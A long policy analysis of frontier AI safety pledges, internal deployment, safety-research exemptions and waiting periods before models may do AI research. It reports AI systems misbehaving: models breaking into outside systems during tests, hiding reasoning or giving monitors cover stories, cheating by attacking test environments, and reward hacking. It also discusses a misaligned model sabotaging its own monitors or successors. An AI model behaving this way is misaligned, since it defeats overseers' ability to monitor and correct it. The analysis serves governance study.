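The older assumption also persists in law and in new proposals. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* traces it to product safety regulation, in which oversight begins when a product enters the market. That works for products such as toasters, which don't help their manufacturers design the next model. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. If the body took "deployment" to mean release, it would start testing a model after the company's own researchers had begun using it.

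A framework can also cover internal use while the company's everyday practice falls short. Stix and colleagues give two reasons to expect weaker safeguards inside a company. Companies have strong reasons to make their public products safe, because they want to keep customers and protect their reputations, but these reasons are weaker for tools that only staff use. Safeguards can also make a model less capable, so researchers may want to do without them.

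Chan told reporters that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought switched-off cyber safeguards might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but he didn't say which ones. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters of its public versions when they broke into three companies' systems during tests.

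This is good evidence about security tests, in which companies often turn safeguards off to see what a model can do, but weaker evidence about ordinary research. OpenAI, for example, now monitors Astra whenever staff run it with tools. Chan complains more generally that the tests companies publish before a release may not reflect how they have been using the model themselves.

### What outsiders can see

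Outsiders know some of what happens inside AI companies. METR spent weeks with Anthropic's internal data, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much research their models do. OpenAI reported the July breach to European regulators as well as to the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The public has also seen some results. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

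But even together, these glimpses don't reliably show how fast research is moving. The proof showed that Anthropic had a very strong model, but not how much that model was helping to build its successor. The breach report covered one incident. METR saw much more, but Anthropic's redactions hid most of the best evidence from readers.

Chan and colleagues call companies' voluntary reporting "incomplete and uneven", and Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on internal models. Some laws now require companies to report on internal risks, but Chan and colleagues think current reporting rules either don't cover AI research adequately or don't specify what to measure.

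Stix and colleagues add that acceleration could be especially hard to spot because researchers might achieve it by making much better use of the chips they already have. Outsiders can often tell that a company is expanding because it buys chips, builds data centres and uses more electricity, but none of those signs need appear in this case. Customers also cannot test a model that stays inside the company the way they can test a released one.

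The company itself may not see everything its models do either, so it could break its pledge while believing that it was keeping it. Investigators used AI tools to review the agents' records from the Hugging Face breach, and Chan called those tools "super, super unreliable". Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave their monitors a cover story.

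### When keeping a model internal does help

A pledge not to release a dangerous model can still work well against some threats. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, withholding it from the public keeps it from nearly everyone who might misuse it. Stix and colleagues accept that limiting a model to selected teams can reduce risk, though it can also leave fewer people able to hold those teams to account.

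Whether the critics are right therefore depends on what the pledge is meant to prevent. A company can mostly keep weapons advice from the public by withholding the model. But a pledge to prevent runaway AI research needs to cover internal use, and so does a pledge to prevent sabotage by a misaligned model, which might have more access to important systems inside the company than outside.

Secrecy could even make a coup easier. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers use an advanced model to seize political power. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plot. The plotters would need fewer people if AI did much of the planning and persuasion, and the public might not know that the model existed. This scenario is speculative, but a pledge about release would not prevent it.

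The distinction matters more as companies consider releasing fewer models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources and found that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. Some people thought the companies should stop training new models altogether.

Keeping the models internal would leave the strongest ones with the people best placed to use them for AI research, even if it might look like the cautious compromise. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for its own use of models.

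### The case against strict limits on internal use

Limits on internal use could do harm even if the critics are right about the gap. Developers often find a model's flaws by using it. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a model that imitates voices, in late 2022 and didn't make it public until early 2024. In the meantime, OpenAI used the prototype for safety research and to design safeguards, an approach that Stix and colleagues call commendable. Without internal use, OpenAI would have had to either release the model with less preparation or not release it at all.

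But a company can find a model's flaws without using the model to develop its successor. Stix and colleagues warn that companies that discover a model's abilities by using it may learn about a security problem only after something has gone wrong. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests allowing only safety testing for a fixed period before any other internal use.

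Such a rule has limits because, as annawang acknowledges, problems that involve large groups of agents, long tasks or a model's memory may not appear in a short test. Some might emerge only once staff use the model for real work. Developers therefore have reason to expand internal use gradually, starting with work in which a misbehaving model could do little damage rather than with training the next model.

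Competition is a more serious objection. In *Three Points on AI Safety*, from a newsletter issue sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that safety measures take money and time, so a company can adopt them only if it has a lead. If the leading companies paused, those behind would catch up, and everyone would have to take more risks to compete.

Decker argues against a complete pause by the leading companies, but part of the argument also applies to internal use. Delaying a release costs a company sales, but its research can continue. Limiting internal use slows the research itself, which is a good reason to expect companies to promise delays to releases more readily than limits on internal use.

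How far a company would fall behind depends on how long the limit lasts. Suppose AI has doubled the pace of progress at two companies, and one stops using AI for research for six weeks. If its progress falls back to the normal pace, it makes six weeks of normal progress instead of twelve. The other company makes six weeks of normal progress in three weeks, so the company that stopped ends up three weeks behind. A year-long limit would put it six months behind.

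If the leading US companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei believes, the leader could probably wait briefly before using each new model without losing its lead, especially if researchers could keep using the old ones. If it gave up AI research tools for a year, it could not expect to stay ahead unless its competitors did the same.

A rule that applied to every company would solve this problem but could create others. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to consider limits, warn that a badly designed system might let a government slow down every company except the one it favours. Delays would also postpone the benefits of better AI, such as new medical treatments.

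### Whether other defects matter more

Some critics are more concerned about who enforces a pledge than about which activities it covers. Freese (2026), in *A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism*, points out that the same company sets the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, bears the losses from stopping and decides what to do. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an anonymous blog post, makes a similar complaint and adds that each company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. Extending a pledge to internal use wouldn't change who enforces it or the company's ability to rewrite it.

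The evidence may also be too weak for anyone to enforce a pledge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is too early to rely on outsiders to "verify" or "audit" safety claims, because companies don't yet make claims precise enough to check.

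Broad coverage also achieves little without a clear threshold. xAI, for example, doesn't define "acceptable" risk. In 2024, a group of scientists that included Turing Award winners proposed a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers internal use, but its threshold is also unclear. A researcher might satisfy it by skimming a summary of a week's work by agents and clicking "approve".

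A clear threshold isn't enough either if crossing it only requires the company to withhold the model from release. To slow AI research, a pledge needs to cover internal use, specify when the company must stop, and hold even when the company has a lot to lose by stopping.

Anthropic's history is the best evidence that a developer's freedom to rewrite its policy can matter more than what the policy covers. Anthropic's old promise to restrict deployment probably covered internal use, but the company removed the promise before ever having to apply it. A clearer rule on internal use might have made the removal more embarrassing, but wouldn't have prevented it.

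| Developer | Is AI speeding up its research? | Do its duties begin only at release? | Can outsiders see its internal use? | Could it keep its pledge while AI research accelerates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, substantially | No, but most earlier duties concern reporting | Partly, with many redactions | Yes, in most situations |
| OpenAI | Yes, by its own figures | No, but the clearest earlier duty concerns hacking | Partly, mostly through its own reports | Yes below its Critical threshold; unclear above it |
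| Google DeepMind | Probably, but by an unknown amount | No; some research use needs an approved safety case | Very little | Yes, until it finds that a model has crossed a threshold |
| Meta | Unknown | Probably not | Very little | Unclear, because some rules may not apply to internal use |
| xAI | Unknown | No, on paper | Very little | Yes, because it has no AI research threshold |
| Amazon | Unknown | Depends on what it counts as deployment | Very little | Yes, if deployment means release |
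| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek | Unknown | They have published no framework | Very little | They have no published framework to break |

The critics' argument fits Amazon best, if Amazon uses the narrow meaning of deployment. It also explains much of the uncertainty about OpenAI's pledge, because a halt to "further development" might still let researchers use a Critical model. OpenAI could remove that uncertainty with one sentence about internal use, but the threshold would still be so high that much of the acceleration could happen before a model reached it.

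Anthropic's larger problem is that its policy rarely requires it to stop anything, and the few cases where it does depend on its competitors. Google DeepMind already has a rule for internal research, so it most needs to test models before that research begins and define what counts as automating it. xAI needs a threshold, and the three Chinese developers still need to publish a framework.

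## Exemptions for alignment and safety research

A pause pledge that covered internal use would still have to specify what staff could keep doing with their models. Most proposals let safety research continue, because ending the pause safely would depend on its results. But companies do much of their safety research with the same models, code and chips as the rest of their research, so the exemption can also allow a lot of other work.

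### What different proposals exempt

The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Research could continue, but the letter asked developers to redirect it towards goals that included making existing systems safer, easier to interpret, more trustworthy and more accurate. Most developers would count greater accuracy as an improvement in capabilities.

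*Coordinated Pausing*, an early scheme from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers stop certain research whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. They would resume after analysing the capabilities and putting safety precautions in place, so ending the pause would require safety work.

When OpenAI moved projects into its secure environments in August 2026, it moved safety and alignment work first. It also continued smaller training runs, partly to check its safeguards and collect evidence that its models were aligned. Safety was therefore a reason to continue some training as well as some internal use.

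Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has no listed exemptions because it only bars using a new frontier model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Staff can use the model for anything else from the first day, including alignment research.

annawang's proposed period of safety testing has the opposite default, because it rules out every other use. The choice of default matters most for work that is hard to classify. Suppose an engineer wants a new model to speed up the software that runs the company's experiments. Under Anthropic's rule, the engineer could start at once by arguing that the aim was cheaper experiments, not more capable models. Under annawang's rule, the engineer would have to wait, because speeding up software is not a safety test.

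### Why a pause needs safety research

A company that pauses for a year without learning anything about making its models safe faces the same risk when it resumes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives this as the reason a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei considers current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them even a year or two and they used that time for alignment.

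Some opponents of a pause similarly argue that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI system to study, so they mostly worked on theory, with occasional small experiments. This is a stronger argument against banning research on existing models than against pausing the development of new ones, because researchers in a pause today could still study GPT-6 Astra and Claude.

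A second argument for the exemption is that the strongest models may be the best safety researchers. IFP, a US think tank, describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

This result is striking, but it comes from two people and one problem, which had a numerical score. IFP warns that AI's gains on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messier ones, and much of alignment is messy in this way. For example, if a model reports that its successor has no hidden goals, researchers have no known answer to check the report against.

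Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that a year or two of safety research, even with AI's help, would be enough to show with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI this way "nebulous" and thinks making the risk very small would take many years. This disagreement with Amodei affects how useful an exemption would be. A short pause with intensive safety research could achieve a lot if Amodei is right. It would still help if Lifland is right, but companies could not count on finishing the research by the time the pause ended.

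The two arguments also support different exemptions. Amodei's argument requires researchers to study a strong model by testing it and examining its internal workings. The argument about AI researchers requires them to use the model, giving it access to code and chips and some freedom to decide what to try next. A pause could allow researchers to study a model without allowing them to use it in this way.

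### Five tasks that are hard to classify

Testing a new model can advance AI research, even though it seems like the easiest task to exempt. Developers need testing to learn what the model can do, whether it misbehaves, and which safeguards it needs. But to find out whether a model can do AI research, testers have to give it AI research to do. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to make a small model's training code run faster, the test measured the model's ability and also produced a faster program. If testers used the company's real training code instead, its researchers could keep the improvement. Test results also show developers which skills to train next, and a good set of test problems can be used as training material.

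Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do things nobody asked for, but it also makes the model a better research assistant. OpenAI gave Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also aims to reduce reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its trainers intended. Training a model not to rig a program's tests can make it both more trustworthy and better at programming.

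Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Developers already use it for safety, including in OpenAI's monitoring. It could also help researchers build better models, for instance by showing why a training method fails or which parts of a network contribute little to its output. But researchers can examine a model's internals without letting it write code for its successor, so interpretability is easier to exempt than most safety research, provided that people or older models do the analysis.

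Monitoring software, which catches models that break rules, adds little to capability directly but can add more indirectly. If OpenAI cut the compute used for monitoring from 20% to 10% of the compute used to run its models, it could run about 9% more agents on the same chips (1.2 / 1.1). Better monitoring can also allow a company to restart paused work, as it did at OpenAI. This is good if the monitoring works, but if the new model is misaligned and helps write the monitors, it could leave gaps in the software meant to catch it.

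The case for an exemption is weakest for work that makes experiments cheaper. A safety team could test twice as many monitors if each test cost half as much, but the team training the next model could use the same cost-saving software. Under the square-root rule in Cotra's model, halving the cost of all a company's experiments would speed up discovery by about 41%. Work like this was also common before people worried about it. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data.

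### Whether test scores can separate safety from capability

A company could try to avoid these judgments by exempting any project that improves a model's score on a safety benchmark, but this would be a poor rule. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general knowledge and reasoning across dozens of models, and found that scores on many of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore raise such a score just by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

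Under a rule based on those benchmarks, the training runs that a pause is supposed to stop could qualify as safety research. *Safetywashing* proposes defining safety research by goals that researchers can measure separately from general capability. This would be a better basis for an exemption, but it wouldn't settle every case. The correlation between safety scores and general capability is calculated across finished models, so it doesn't show what a particular project contributed. A project might improve a score that is uncorrelated with general capability and still produce software that speeds up all of the company's research.

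OpenAI's results for Astra have a similar problem. In a test of requests for forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for Sol, and it stopped attacking the surrounding systems. OpenAI credits its alignment work, including changes to early training and more careful grading during reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but Astra is also more capable, so comparing it with Sol can't show how much of the improvement came from each cause. To find out, OpenAI could train two copies of the same model, one with the new alignment methods and one without, and compare their safety and general ability.

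### How the exemption could undermine a pause

A company can take advantage of a broad exemption without lying about its research. Suppose that on the third day of Anthropic's waiting period, a safety team has the new model build a tool that makes small experiments cheaper, so that the team can test hundreds of monitors. On day 15, the pre-training team starts using the tool. Nobody has broken the rule, since the tool was built for safety research, but the new model has helped develop the next one during the waiting period, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

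AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation, predicts that regulators will have great difficulty separating safety research from capability research. Companies know far more about their own work than regulators do, and most projects will probably involve both kinds of research.

The argument that safety depends on strong models can widen the exemption. *The Checklist*, an essay about what succeeding at AI safety would involve for Anthropic, states that the company's safety work depends largely on "access to frontier technology" and lists a botched pre-training run as one threat to that access. This is reasonable for a company that wants to study the most advanced models, but a pause that exempted everything safety research depends on would have to exempt training the next frontier model.

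The other objection is that exempting alignment research would give a new model access to the work where sabotage could do the most damage, even if every exempt project were purely about safety. A model that helps with this research may be able to see the tests its successor will face, the software that will monitor it and the data that will shape its goals. AI Futures Project favours restricting new models partly because this delays the point at which an AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself.

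Safety work has already led to harm. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test of hacking ability, the kind of evaluation that nearly every exemption would allow. Exempt work needs at least the same security as other work, as OpenAI's August rules required, but the breach doesn't mean companies should stop testing.

### Designs that narrow the exemption

The simplest way to narrow the exemption is to list a few permitted tasks. annawang would permit only safety testing, except in emergencies. If a harmful model were already causing damage, for example, an outside auditor could let the company use one named new model early to respond to that incident. A public body would then confirm or revoke the permission. annawang doesn't count further training of the new model as internal use, so a company could keep training it to follow instructions without showing that this was safety work.

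A list of exemptions this short would leave little room to relabel other work as exempt. The drawback is that researchers could not use the new model for alignment research until the wait ended, although they could still use older models. "Safety testing" would also need a definition, ideally one that prevents staff from reusing anything a model produces during a test, such as faster training code.

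IFP would instead specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. Once a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from those activities to safety research, better defences for society, or products for customers. Safety research would then need no general exemption. But an activity such as running automated experiments could serve both safety research and the risky kinds, so whoever wrote the list would face the same borderline cases.

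#### Limits on computing power

Other designs limit how much computing power a company uses for each kind of work. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capability research. Such a cap exempts safety research by definition, which gives a company a reason to label its research as safety research whenever it can.

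AI Futures Project tries to remove that incentive by making companies publish their safety work. In its main example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research. A company with 100,000 chips could then use at most 5,000 for private capability research. It could also donate the safety share to outside nonprofits.

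By default, a company would have to publish the results and code from its safety share, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design. If it used that share to find a better training method, it would pay the full cost and its competitors would get the method for free, so auditors would not have to decide whether each published project was really about safety. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, but auditors would make sure that any advance in capabilities became public.

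Publishing safety research could lead a company to keep its best models and production code out of the experiments to avoid revealing them. The research would then be less informative about the systems that matter most. AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, so that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raising the share once the rules work.

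Even then, safety research would probably advance capabilities somewhat. In estimating the effects of the plan, AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% allocated to safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% allocated to them directly. Because the official allowance for capability research is only 5%, even this modest spillover would, on that assumption, double the effective share to 10%.

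A limit on all research computing would avoid the need to classify projects. The 2026 proposal *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* includes a hard cap on total research and development computing, with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. If such a cap counted safety research too, no company could escape it by relabelling a project as safety research. But safety teams would then compete with capability teams for the same limited computing, and they might lose under commercial pressure.

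None of these limits controls which model a company uses, so a small share of the chips could still run a powerful new model with access to sensitive systems. elifland and romeo would ideally combine a cap on computing power with a restriction on using new models for AI research.

AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from such a restriction, but it would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. It also suggests a compromise in which companies could do AI safety research only with the computing power whose results they had to publish.

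#### Outside approval

Outsiders could also approve exempt work. AI Futures Project describes a version of its safety share that doesn't require publication. Auditors would instead check that the company was using the computing power for safety. They would also estimate how much its frontier models would gain from what it learned about capabilities, and the required share would change accordingly. This would protect trade secrets, but auditors would have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, which the publication requirement was meant to avoid.

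For internal use, approval would work best if auditors considered both the project's purpose and what the model could access. For example, they might let a new model suggest ideas for a monitor but not change the monitor used to oversee it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, who could in principle make such judgments. As published, however, the company's 14-day rule does not require outside approval before staff call a project safety research.

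Assessors could instead judge the total risk from all of a company's activities and let the company choose its projects. They would not need to label research, and a company would gain nothing by calling a dangerous project safety work. But AI Futures Project warns that such a system might not reward long-term alignment research enough. A company could keep its risk low this month with better monitoring, while a project that might make much stronger models safe in two years would not improve its current assessment.

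## Waiting periods before a new model may do AI research

Under a waiting period, a company's staff may not use a new model to improve future ones until a fixed time after its training. Unlike most pause pledges, this restricts AI research directly. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. In an essay that covered this wait, Amodei also proposed a much longer one for the whole industry, set by law.

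A waiting period applies to every sufficiently strong new model, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous or that research has doubled in speed. This avoids the arguments over measurement that surround AI research thresholds.

### Anthropic's 14-day rule

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the rule Häggström quotes. Amodei calls this a "first small step towards a speed limit". According to Constantin, he also describes the waiting period as an experiment and says it may get longer.

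Anthropic was under pressure to do something about recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that on the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

The rule doesn't define the frontier, which could mean the best model Anthropic has trained or the best model anyone has trained. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that beats all its earlier ones but is weaker than OpenAI's best. Its researchers would have to wait to use the model for AI research under the first definition, but could use it immediately under the second. The rule also doesn't specify how large an advance has to be.

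From the first day, the rule allows all uses of the new model except AI research, and staff can keep using every older model for any research.

The restriction ends on day 15, whatever Anthropic has learned by then. The rule doesn't require Anthropic to test the model during the wait, or to extend the wait if a test goes badly. Anthropic could still separately decide to hold the model back, as it did when it postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Google DeepMind's rule, by contrast, requires an approved safety case but sets no minimum wait. Combining the two rules would work well, because reviewers need time to examine a safety case.

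The rule doesn't assign anyone to check that Anthropic follows it, though the company's embedded evaluators could probably find out whether researchers had started using a new model for AI research early. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log their computing jobs, including which model each one used. They suggest that these records could also verify a waiting period.

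### Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit

Under Amodei's proposed law, companies would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to enhance future frontier models. A qualified government agency could increase the wait substantially.

Amodei presents recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum, from routine tasks that AI has done at AI companies for years to "full RSI", in which models build their own successors, one after another, without any human intervention or understanding. He believes AI can't do full RSI yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try. He wants a principled line somewhere between the two.

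A waiting period doesn't really draw that line, because it bans all capability research for a while and then allows all of it. After the 60 or 90 days, this rule alone would not stop a model from building its successor without human help, but it would limit how often that could happen. If each model needs the help of the one just before it, a company can produce at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, four with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait.

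Amodei thinks even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This is probably the best argument for a waiting period. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Companies now take months to produce a new generation, so a limit of 26 a year, or one every two weeks, has no effect on the number of generations. It would matter only if AI made development far faster.

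The word "significantly" could weaken the law. Suppose regulators counted an update as significant only if it made research at least 5% faster. A company could then make five updates of 4% each, which together would make research about 22% faster (1.04⁵ ≈ 1.22), without having to wait. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each update with the last model that had completed a wait, not with the previous update.

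### A nine-month wait

AI Futures Project suggests a far longer period. Under its best-guess version, companies could not use a model to conduct or assist AI research until nine months after it finished training.

With a wait this long, customers would usually get a model before the company's own researchers could use it to develop the next one. At Anthropic, staff have instead been about two months of progress ahead of the public on average. AI Futures Project thinks giving customers access first would help society respond, because people would see what a model could do before it began to speed up research.

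The rule also slows research more when AI is improving quickly, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the newest one. AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt there will be runaway acceleration in AI research could therefore accept the rule, because they would expect the older model to be nearly as good and researchers to lose little by using it.

The alternative is to fix a level of capability and ban AI research by any model above it. elifland and romeo call this a "freeze", as opposed to a "lag", in which the permitted level rises as models age. AI Futures Project thinks one country could adopt a permanent freeze by itself only if the level were fairly high. A lag is easier to accept because researchers can eventually use every model.

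elifland and romeo rate lags and freezes about as highly as limits on computing power for capability research, or slightly lower. A limit on computing power slows research immediately, while much of a lag's benefit comes later. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers restricting internal deployment. elifland and romeo consider the choice close enough that advocates should back whichever policy is clearly more feasible, if one is.

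A waiting period may be more politically feasible, because the company can still sell the new model and train the next one in the meantime. But someone has to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. AI Futures Project would leave this to auditors who could look at what the model was doing, and thinks this would work after some trial and error.

### Registering checkpoints with an auditor

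annawang proposes a wait that starts before training is over. The developer would save checkpoints throughout training and send an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint calculated from its exact weights. Staff could use a checkpoint for anything beyond safety testing only after a minimum number of days had passed since the filing. The minimum would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because problems in more capable models may take longer to appear.

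The auditor can use a hash to record when a particular version of the model existed, without receiving the model. If the company changed the weights, the hash would almost certainly change too, so staff could not register a weak early version and later pass off the finished model as the same one. But a hash doesn't show whether anyone has used that version, so the auditor would need other evidence of use.

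The scheme would cover a whole model family once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This largely solves the problem of small updates, because their gains add up until the family is covered. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption for a family above that level would face a penalty, which annawang does not specify.

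annawang considered stopping training as well until the wait was over, but rejected the idea. Developers would then have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing, since each one would hold up their work. Better training methods would also accumulate during the delay, ready for the company to use all at once.

### Research with released models only

Brinton would replace the fixed number of days with a rule that companies may use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton argues that this would let the public see an acceleration as it happened and ease the race between companies, without hurting their revenue much or losing the US lead over China.

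Under the rule, a company would also give up more by withholding a model, because it would lose the research benefit as well as the sales. *Beware delaying public deployment* makes the related point that delaying a release is unwise unless the company also delays development and internal deployment.

The drawback is that researchers who wanted a new model would have a reason to push for its release. Contrary to the claim in Brinton's title, a model that is unsafe for the public isn't always unsafe for AI research. A model that gives good advice on hacking could be harmful if released to the public but fairly safe if used only by a few well-monitored researchers. If a company released such a model early to keep its research going, the rule would have increased one risk while reducing another.

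### The rules applied to one model

Claude Mythos Preview can illustrate how much these proposals differ. This example assumes that each rule was in force in early 2026 and that the waiting period began on February 24, when Anthropic's staff got the model, though training may have ended earlier.

| Rule | What staff could not do with the model while waiting | When AI research could have started |
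|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | Research on improving future models | March 10 |
| annawang's 10 to 90 days | Anything except safety testing | March 6 to May 25 |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Enhance future frontier models | April 25 to May 25 |
| AI Futures Project's nine months | Conduct or assist AI research | November 24 |
| Brinton's released models only | Internal research | Never, because Anthropic did not release this model to the public |

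Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic's researchers would have had to wait for a model of this generation until June, when the company released Claude Fable 5. Under the nine-month rule, they would have started working with Mythos Preview two weeks after Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2.

### How much time a wait costs

A 14-day wait doesn't delay the next model by 14 days, because the old model keeps working. The time lost in each generation is

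*w* × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

where *w* is the length of the wait and the speeds are how fast research goes with each model. The formula assumes that a generation takes longer than the wait.

Suppose the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast as the old one did. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken about 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose about 2.3 days. The table gives the loss for other waits and speedups.

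| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one | Days lost with a 14-day wait | Days lost with a 60-day wait | Days lost with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 0.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 1.2 times | 2.3 | 10 | 15 |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 times | 7 | 30 | 45 |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row of the table is right. Four successive improvements of 1.2 times would roughly double the speed of research, so the 1.2 row already assumes rapid change.

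The formula doesn't work for the nine-month rule if new models arrive more often than every nine months. Suppose a new model arrives every three months and each makes research 1.2 times as fast as the one before. When the rule took effect, researchers would have to go back three generations, and their work would slow to about 58% of its previous speed (1 ÷ 1.2³). The slowdown would then shrink somewhat, because new models would take longer to build and nine months would cover fewer generations.

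### Whether 14 days is too short

Häggström considers Anthropic's offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He assumes that once full recursive self-improvement begins, there will be six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic, partly because it assumes no progress happens during the waits.

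The waits would cause a much shorter delay if the old model stayed in use for research. If each generation made research 1.2 times as fast, six waits would add 14 days in total. Even if each generation doubled the speed of research, they would add only 42 days, half of Häggström's figure.

He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei now proposes slowing to 85 when the driver should stop. With the illustrative figures of 120 days per model generation and a wait that adds 2.3 days, the equivalent slowdown would be only to about 88 km/h.

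More detailed modelling gives larger but still modest delays. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. In their results, a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They say the effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

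These delays are longer than the 14 and 60 days that six generations would add up to in the 1.2 row. A rapid acceleration could involve more generations or bigger jumps between them, and either would increase the total delay from each wait. The results also suggest diminishing returns, since a wait more than four times as long produces only 3.4 times the delay.

Lifland reports similar estimates. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimates for the longer wait also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland's estimates don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's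 results, because both sets of estimates come from AI Futures Project's modelling.

These delays are all far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in his September essay. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time. A one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months if the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, and a longer one if each additional week of waiting added less delay.

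Lifland still calls Anthropic's 14 days "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. In the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run postpones dangerous capabilities by an estimated two or three days only, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Keeping the 14-day rule throughout a period of rapid acceleration would therefore probably do more than that single delay.

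Anthropic could also use the wait to test the model. Two weeks would allow much more testing than the 24-hour review it gave Mythos Preview, but the rule doesn't require Anthropic to use the time for tests.

### Models that work before training ends

Anthropic's waiting period starts "after training", so it is unclear whether the rule covers checkpoints that researchers use before training ends. If it doesn't, researchers could avoid most of the delay without breaking the rule.

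Suppose a late checkpoint makes research 1.18 times as fast as the previous model did, and the finished model makes it 1.2 times as fast. If researchers can keep using the checkpoint during the 14-day wait, the wait delays their work by less than six hours. They couldn't use the finished model yet, but they would already be using a nearly identical one to build the next model.

Starting tests late is also a safety problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Two weeks of testing after training would also come too late if a misaligned checkpoint had already tampered with its successor.

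annawang's scheme deals with this by counting the days separately for each checkpoint. During a long training run, researchers could start using a checkpoint once its wait was over, while the latest version was still waiting. They would always be at least 10 days behind, or 90 if the minimum rose that far.

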